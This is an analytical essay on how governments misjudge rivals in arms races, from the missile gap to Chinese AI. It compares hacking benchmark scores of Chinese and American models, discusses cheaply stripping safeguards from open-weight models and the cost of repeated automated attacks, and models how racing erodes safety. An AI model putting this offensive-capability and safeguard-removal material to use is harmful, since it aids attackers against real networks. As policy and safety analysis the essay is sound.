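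This doesn't prove that the false estimate caused the build-up. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, McNamara recalled learning within about three weeks of taking office that the gap favoured the United States. He didn't know how many missiles the Soviets intended to build, so he arrived at 1,000 missiles by asking how many they could build in seven years. "Now, we were wrong," he said, because the Soviets built fewer than they could have. He had set a planning estimate above his best guess, and he could not have predicted the number of Soviet missiles in 1968 from a correct count in 1961.

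The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* forecast 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964. It added that the United States planned to have about 850 by then, enough to match even the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast of the Soviet force. In mid-1964, American intelligence put the Soviet total at 205 to 235 launchers, according to an estimate published by the State Department.

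That November, Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* reported that several White House staff members thought McNamara's programme too large, while the armed services thought it too small. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967, and the general who commanded its nuclear forces had asked for 10,000. McNamara argued that the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a Pentagon study of December 1960 had concluded that the United States could retaliate strongly even against "threats larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates". The corrected estimate may have helped McNamara hold the total at 1,000, but he didn't base his argument on it.

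Politics probably kept the number from falling further. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Johnson that adding to the strategic forces would soon serve no useful purpose. By his figures, raising the Minuteman force from 1,000 to 1,400 missiles would increase the share of Soviet industry it could help destroy from 87% to 90%. He suggested in the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public". The word "now" implies that he had expected resistance earlier, even though a newspaper columnist had published the main findings of the corrected estimate four days after the agencies finished it.

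Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the ICBM forward by about five years. This estimate is hard to accept for the missile itself, because the United States had already attempted a test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. The alarm could only have made the programme faster and larger. Some of the response was also useful. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes part of it as an overdue adjustment, and missiles in scattered underground silos were harder to destroy in a surprise attack, regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had.

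McNamara came to believe that the American surplus drove the Soviets into their own huge build-up, much as the spiral model predicts. But the Soviets had begun designing their second generation of ICBMs by about 1958, and American intelligence thought they wanted several hundred in any case. The American build-up may have made them want more.

Telling the Soviets the truth was also risky. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech announcing that the United States was ahead. Belfield argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, led to the largest nuclear test in history nine days later and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The test is weak evidence for this, because Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke. Still, exposing Khrushchev's bluff took away an advantage he had been using, and a year later he tried to put shorter-range missiles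 in Cuba.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo. Existing machines mostly did arithmetic and stored records. The "fifth generation" would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once, and would eventually hold conversations in ordinary language. The planners aimed for up to a billion logical steps per second. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, began work in 1982 with researchers on loan from Japan's electronics companies.

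Many Americans expected the plan to succeed. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the ministry had a reputation for choosing industries and dominating them. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort in response.

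Three large programmes followed:

- The US military's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. It promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle.
- American computer and chip companies founded a joint research company, MCC, under a former deputy director of the CIA. Congress relaxed antitrust law in 1984 to make such cooperation easier.
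- Britain's Alvey Programme, also begun in 1983, planned to spend £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry.

Japan spent about $400 million on ICOT, and DARPA alone spent more than twice that on its supposed response. DARPA had its own reasons for wanting a large computing programme, and the Japanese threat helped persuade Congress to fund it. Without Japan, the American programme might have been smaller, but it would probably still have existed.

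ICOT built working parallel computers and an operating system for them, but it did not come close to building a computer that could converse like a person. The machines needed unusual software, ordinary computers were improving quickly, and almost nobody wanted to buy the results. In 1992 Japan offered the software free to anyone. Japanese companies had lent researchers to the project but had not reorganised their businesses around it, which an observer who imagined a single "Japan Inc." might have expected them to do.

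The Americans had misjudged the technology as well as the rival. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and DARPA also relied heavily on them. These programs proved expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. An observer who understood Japan's plans could therefore still have expected too much from them by sharing the planners' faith in the method.

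DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in the late 1980s, several years before ICOT finished. Its new head of computing research had lost patience with the American results, and the agency moved money towards faster parallel computers. British ministers declined to fund a successor to Alvey on the same scale. Better information about Japan didn't cause the cutbacks in either country. The money wasn't all wasted, since DARPA's work on self-driving vehicles led to later research. The systems of the time were also too weak to do much harm, even if anyone rushed them.

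### Cases of underestimation

The United States underestimated the Soviet Union's nuclear program and sped up its own when it discovered the mistake. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A few months later, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, despite opposition from leading physicists including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

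Sputnik had a similar effect. The National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) concludes that American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first ICBM tests and the satellite. The shock led the United States to create NASA and what became DARPA, pass a law that paid for scientific education, and start or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It also led directly to an overestimate of Soviet strength, as the intelligence agencies produced their estimate of 500 missiles within ten weeks of Sputnik. Analysts who had just missed a real advance were poorly placed to dismiss the next one, and the CIA later listed Sputnik's influence among the causes of the overestimate.

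Soviet leaders overestimated American capability in biological weapons and also misjudged American intentions. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat. Partly for that reason, they broke the treaty themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had in fact destroyed its stocks and closed its programme.

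Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. They had grounds for suspicion after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's real scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The error left Western countries unprepared for some of the weapons, but it also meant the United States saw no reason to resume its own programme, as it might have done if it had known the truth in 1975.

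The Soviet mistake lasted even longer. Nixon had announced his decision publicly, but Soviet officials thought it was a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found that the Americans had been telling the truth for 22 years. His discovery came too late to prevent the Soviet work done in those years. The Soviet Union dissolved later that month, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the work in 1992.

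### The argument over mistaken sprints

Belfield concludes from his two main cases that no one should support a sprint unless they are highly confident that a rival is sprinting too. He worries that people concerned about AI safety will one day believe there is more than a 10% chance that an unsafe rival will reach AGI first, and will respond by backing a crash programme of their own. If the rival isn't racing, they will have hastened the danger they wanted to avoid. He also warns them about secrecy, since the RAND analysts trusted the false estimates partly because they were classified.

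One reader replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1942 a murderous government might have been the first to get the bomb, and the Americans had to weigh how bad that would be as well as how likely. A physicist who put the chance of a German bomb at one in five could hardly claim to be highly confident of a German sprint, but by the time he was, it might have been too late to respond. Belfield accepted the point about the early years of the war. When he and Christian Ruhl presented the argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), they wrote that the scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942, given how little they knew.

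This concession weakens the rule, but much of the argument still holds. Belfield and Ruhl still maintain that better intelligence would have been very valuable and that governments should look for it before accepting that they are in a race. Satellites settled the missile question about a year after they first returned film. If they had flown three years earlier, Congress might have asked for fewer missiles. Another reader suggested that the Manhattan Project's real tragedy was that it continued after the German threat had gone, and Belfield agrees that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

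Another objection is that Belfield discusses two overestimates at length but mentions the Soviet atomic bomb and the British and German battleship race before the First World War only in passing. In the battleship race, each side may have judged the other correctly. Belfield answered that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, and that somebody else should count how often each error occurs. Such a count would be difficult because an overestimate that leads to a thousand missiles ends up in memoirs and official histories, while one that a sceptical minister ignores may leave no trace. But people also remember underestimates that end in a surprise like Sputnik, so it is hard to say which error is overrepresented in the historical record.

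The strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts with results and thought the missile gap had misled everyone about the usual direction of error. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after briefly overestimating Soviet deployments, the United States underestimated them for much longer. For example, McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised the forecast for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 Soviet launchers to 600–700. Wohlstetter had a stake in the question, because he was one of the RAND analysts who had warned that a Soviet surprise attack could succeed, but his evidence still rules out any claim that the United States always overestimated the Soviets.

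The two errors differed in size as well as frequency. The 1960 forecast for the following year was at least 35 times too high, while the forecast that McNamara revised was roughly 15% too low by his new figures. The difference is much smaller when counted in missiles, with the first forecast about 140 to 200 too high and the second about 100 too low. The first error made a weak rival seem able to destroy America's bombers on the ground, but the second hardly changed the balance, because by then both countries had plenty of missiles.

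The United States also responded more to underestimates than to overestimates. It sped up when it discovered that it had underestimated the Soviets in 1949 and 1957, but it didn't slow down much when it learned that it had overestimated Germany and then the Soviet Union. One explanation, which Belfield applies to Soviet biological weapons, is that a large programme gives officials, officers and companies an interest in continuing it. The programmes that governments did abandon had lost their appeal for other reasons. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons when the United States already had nuclear ones, and DARPA cut its AI research because it was disappointed with the technology.

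## Has the United States overestimated Chinese AI?

During the missile gap, American analysts overestimated both how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how fast it was building more. Some Americans hold similar beliefs about Chinese AI, thinking that Chinese models already match American ones at hacking and that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build AGI. Either belief could be true without the other, so each has to be checked separately. Testers have measured hacking ability directly, but most of the evidence about a programme comes from official documents and spending.

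### Claims about GLM-5.2 and 360

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 prompted claims in June 2026 that China had caught up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it performed "on par with leading U.S. models" when two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, tested it on finding software flaws and investigating security problems. The Wall Street Journal then reported that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos in some bug-finding tests but trailed American models in other areas. Websites that summarised the article kept this caveat in the text but left it out of the headline, as in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).

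An attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills, and notes that Anthropic had claimed a leap in both for Mythos Preview. Tests by Semgrep and Graphistry had shown little about whether GLM-5.2 could build exploits. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concluded at the time that these tests supported only "a narrow claim around assisted security analysis".

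In July, the US government's testers at CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 builds exploits (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which supplies the flaws so that the model doesn't have to find them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, well below Mythos Preview (57.2%) and two models already released to the public, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%). It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged its overall cyber ability to be about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2.

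These results are consistent with Semgrep's, because GLM-5.2 could be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, but they contradict the headlines. Z.ai was not to blame for the headlines, since it had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranks between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on that test (41.7% versus 60.7%), but only 12 points below it on a public programming test. Z.ai may have tuned its model to the public test, or that test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

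The Chinese security company 360 made bolder claims about hacking. It said its AI had found nearly 1,000 previously unknown flaws by April, including some in Microsoft Office, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a new tool, Tulongfeng, as the "Chinese Mythos" and raised the count to 3,432. The Chinese government had confirmed 105 of these flaws, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. That is only 3%, though the rest may be real flaws that nobody has checked yet. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious.

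Some coverage went further than Zhou did. VUB's *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it's built an AI bug-finder* (2026) says in its full headline that 360 claimed its tool was "better than Anthropic's Mythos model". But The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reported that Zhou admitted the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones. He said that 360 compensated by combining models with security expertise and automated tools. According to it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*, the security researcher Eugenio Benincasa thought that 360's AI fell short of the reasoning Anthropic had described for Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up single stages of the work but doesn't operate alone.

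Benincasa also gave a reason not to dismiss 360. Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report software flaws to the authorities before publishing them, so the Chinese state can learn of thousands of flaws even from a mediocre tool. Anyone who looked only at the quality of Chinese models would miss this advantage.

### Kimi K3 and the earlier tests

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, it admitted that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but described its performance as "frontier-level". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the statement in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 465*) and suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the standard benchmarks. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the government tests a week later gave his suspicion some support.

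In those tests, UK AISI and CAISI ran K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The leading American models achieved full code execution, the benchmark's top level, on an average of 20 flaws. K3 didn't achieve it on any, and its overall score of 32% came from the lower levels. The American models' overall scores averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

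K3 was still clearly better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out only a month earlier and averaged 11 steps. K3's safeguards also did nothing to stop it from attacking.

American testers had seen the same combination of strong general scores and weak hacking before. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, and the two were within a point of each other on a broad test of knowledge. But K2 Thinking solved only 40.0% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's R1, which had alarmed investors that January, solved only 16.7%. DeepSeek's later V3.1 solved 40.0%, and K2 Thinking did not improve on that.

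The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would get plenty of material on programming and general knowledge but little on exploits. This explanation fits the scores but is still a guess. Building exploits may simply be harder than the tasks in general benchmarks, in which case any developer some months behind would show the same pattern.

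### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

Chinese developers soon improved at exploits too. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own tests again showed a difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. On CyberGym, where a model must find a flaw and trigger an error to prove it, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

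| Model | Announced (2026) | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 78% | Z.ai, via eWeek |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% | Z.ai, via eWeek |

Testers set up ExploitBench differently, so small differences between rows mean little. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint British and American report. Still, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score four months after Anthropic announced that model.

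Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to a Z.ai statement in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), all the gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a base model to carry out tasks. This makes distillation a less convincing explanation for weak hacking, unless Z.ai found a way around the American safeguards. Z.ai also improved so quickly that an official who still judged it by CAISI's July score in late August would have badly underestimated the company.

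In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They relied on an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, which implies a lag of four or five months. The committees were right that the lag was under six months, but Z.ai had not caught up, because Anthropic had released the much stronger Mythos 5 by then. AISI later found that Moonshot's October model matched Mythos 5, which also implies a lag of about four months.

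The committees' stronger argument was that anyone can download Z.ai's model, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. They estimated that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

### How far to trust the tests

The K3 result is based on little testing. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and its hosting limited the testers to a few tests. They called their findings preliminary and based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, whose 41 flaws all come from one piece of software. A wider set of tasks might have narrowed or widened the gap between K3 and the American models. But that gap, at 44 points, is too large to blame on a set-up difference like the one that changed GLM-5.2's score by three points.

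Averages can also make K3 look less dangerous than it is. K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, but if it is 10%, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, 22 attempts would cost roughly $6,600. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

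CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American models looking better. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicised the K3 result as proof that the United States still led. But there are reasons to trust the figures. British testers shared the work, and ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot could run it and publish a different score. Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly. Other American officials have the opposite interest, because a committee that wants money to respond to China benefits if the gap looks small.

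The testers switched off some safeguards on the American models, so those models' scores overstate what a criminal could get from a subscription to one. K3 hardly refused anything, so leaving its safeguards on barely lowered its scores.

No outside tester can measure models that Chinese companies or agencies keep to themselves. The American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton argues that testing models alone also understates the danger, because attackers combine models with tools and with software that lets the models act on their own. Its paper *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used such autonomous systems against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. The company sells cyber defence, so it benefits when people are alarmed, but 360 similarly says that tools can compensate for a weaker model.

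A model can also do serious harm without being near the frontier, and whether it is four or eight months behind the best American model makes little difference to the victims. In September and October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial companies with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees. The model's Chinese origin doesn't reveal who the attacker was.

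### Estimates of the overall gap

Estimates of China's overall lag in 2026 ranged from weeks to a year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the lag at 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese. Mozilla estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. After K3, Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was using every means it had to keep its lag to 6 to 8 months.

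The direction was also in dispute. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. That was a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with tests that showed a lag of about four months in hacking that autumn.

Other analysts expressed the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, calculated that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

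A gap of 6% and a lag of six months can both be correct, because many benchmarks have become so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small gap even if the models differ greatly on the hardest tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best American model on each of three mathematics tests, where all the scores were at least 95%, but it was 36 points behind on ExploitBench. On a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, a difference of about 5%. But GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was 30% below that of Mythos 5. Anyone who used the gap on a general index to judge hacking ability would overestimate Chinese models, at least on these tests.

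### Is China running a crash programme for AGI?

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's 793-page annual report contains no evidence for this claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme.

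If China has no crash AI programme, Americans who believe it has one will probably expect too much of future Chinese models, even if they judge the current ones correctly. Similarly, the American belief in 1959 that the Soviets were mass-producing missiles led analysts to forecast a force that never appeared.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that there was no visible sign of China concentrating its AI research in a single project to build AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national goal. The government mainly wanted companies and public services to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. It was also promising private companies more freedom, which would be odd if it were about to start such a project.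 They thought the real race to AGI was between American companies.

Evidence from 2026 largely supports the view that the Chinese government's stated aims do not center on AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for using AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the five-year plan published in March, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that surpasses people. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks a true AGI would need a body.

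Spending is better evidence than official language, because a government can hide its goals more easily than a huge construction project. A Chinese programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost roughly $80 billion a year today. Transformer found no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a state project of that size would require. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent.

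One reply is that a secret programme would look much like this from outside. Governments choose what their official documents reveal, and the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons. Chinese leaders may also have changed their minds after R1 showed that their companies could compete. Counting data centres in China would also miss any chips used abroad, and McGuire reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, it shows that a Chinese company can get around export controls, but it is weak evidence of a national project with first claim on the country's chips.

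Others argue that China doesn't need a crash programme to reach AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and American companies lead the world without a government programme of this kind. So the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project doesn't mean that Chinese AI will stay behind. But this argument doesn't support the commission's call for an American state programme, because the alleged rival may have been a handful of companies with much less money than OpenAI.

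The House committees found more state involvement than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described. State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were helping Chinese developers survive heavy losses. China's cabinet had ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But the committees believed that China aimed to win customers and make other countries dependent on its technology. They did not allege a crash programme for AGI in any of their five main findings, although they had received classified briefings and had every reason to publicise one. The report's classified annex might contain more.

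Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) gives a more plausible picture of Chinese priorities. It argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, getting people to use AI, and building it into machines, partly because they have fewer advanced chips and partly because the government wants them to. Developers can work around a chip shortage and still produce powerful models, as Z.ai and Moonshot did. The public evidence therefore supports the view that China is making a serious effort in AI, but not Helberg's description of a state-run sprint.

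### Lobbying with the China argument

Some people who warned about a Chinese programme stood to gain from the response. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding so that OpenAI could keep up. Transformer, which takes the story from the New Yorker, quotes an official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

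Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered a law that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the law would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements making a similar argument against state AI laws. In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google warned the government that early restrictions on open-weight models would hand the field to China.

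The claims about GLM-5.2 became part of this argument. OODA Loop's summary of the Wall Street Journal article predicted that China's progress would put pressure on the White House as it revised its AI policy, and mentioned fears that restrictions on American models were giving Beijing an advantage in cyberwarfare. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, concluded that export controls had failed to prevent a Chinese company from matching a restricted American model at finding flaws. A claim of parity makes both arguments more urgent, though neither depends entirely on parity.

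A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Companies also use the China argument to support opposite policies, so it is weak evidence of which way a lobbyist is likely to exaggerate. Anthropic has used it to call for stricter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has said that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic's position assumes that China is dangerous enough to need stopping, but weak enough for a lack of chips to hold it back. The Chinese editors who introduced the think tank's report on Huxiu faced a similar tension, calling China one of the world's leaders in AI while dismissing the American fears as material for lobbying.

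Transformer has interests too. It discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The article shows that companies repeated the China argument for years because it was useful to them, but not that they disbelieved it.

### The record of American underestimation

When the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, some experts thought it led China in AI by three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that the lead in reasoning models had shrunk to months. The experts may have been right about the gap in 2022, particularly if they were including chips, but they were wrong to expect it to last.

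Similar surprises followed. AISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lagged in hacking shrank by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, and Moonshot released K3 well before Dario Amodei had expected a Chinese model that strong. He had underestimated how quickly Moonshot would improve, though by less than K3's world ranking implied, because K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks.

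The surprise then led to the opposite error, overestimating Chinese AI, much as Sputnik had helped create the false belief in a missile gap. On 22 July Chow reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". His newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had just released one of the new Chinese models. The next day UK AISI and CAISI published K3's hacking results, which clearly showed that the American lead in hacking was still several months.

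Overestimation is easier to prove in these cases, because testers gave the same tasks to Chinese and American models and found that the claims of parity in June and July were wrong. But those claims came mostly from headlines, and the American government's testers never endorsed them. Among experts and company leaders, the better-documented mistake is underestimating how fast China would catch up. That mistake also lasted much longer. CAISI took about three weeks to show that GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos, while the idea of a lasting three-year lead survived for more than two years before R1 discredited it.

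## How does belief in a strong rival change speed and safety?

The United States has both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI, but the two errors don't simply have opposite effects. Overestimating a rival can make a developer hurry, take risks or give up, depending on who makes the mistake and how close the race then appears to be. Researchers study these responses with race models, in which each imaginary team pursues its own interests under a few rules. These models help identify when a wrong belief is dangerous, though they can't predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do.

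### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

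A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the follower must set its safety below the leader's by slightly more than the capability gap. Its expected payoff is then almost

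leader's safety − gap.

If it lets the leader win, it gets

leader's safety × (1 − enmity).

The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake. If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

This version of the model assumes that both teams know the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also examine teams that know less, but not a leader who is wrong about the gap. The model's rule can still illustrate what would happen in that case. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.6. A leader who knows this chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader overestimates the follower and thinks the gap is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The leader gains nothing from this cut, because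 at a safety level of 0.6 it would at worst have tied with a follower that took no precautions, whose AI would have been certain to cause a disaster.

The harm from this error depends on enmity:

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if the leader knows the gap is 0.6 | Chance of disaster if it thinks the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

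Overestimating a rival's capabilities adds the most risk at a moderate enmity of 0.6, where a well-informed leader could only just maintain complete safety. Bitter enemies would take large risks even if they knew each other's capabilities exactly, and friendly rivals have no reason to take any.

The leader can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the follower. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.2, but the leader thinks the gap is 0.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, instead of the 0.2 it would choose if it had judged correctly. A follower who knows the true gap can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. The leader then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 60% instead of 80%. A government that cares mainly about winning and a bystander who cares mainly about safety could therefore disagree about which error is worse.

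### When a follower gives up

Capability is fixed in this model, so a team can't work harder or drop out. In real races, a follower who sees little chance of winning has less reason to keep spending money. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Overestimating the leader makes a follower's chances look worse, so it can slow a race.

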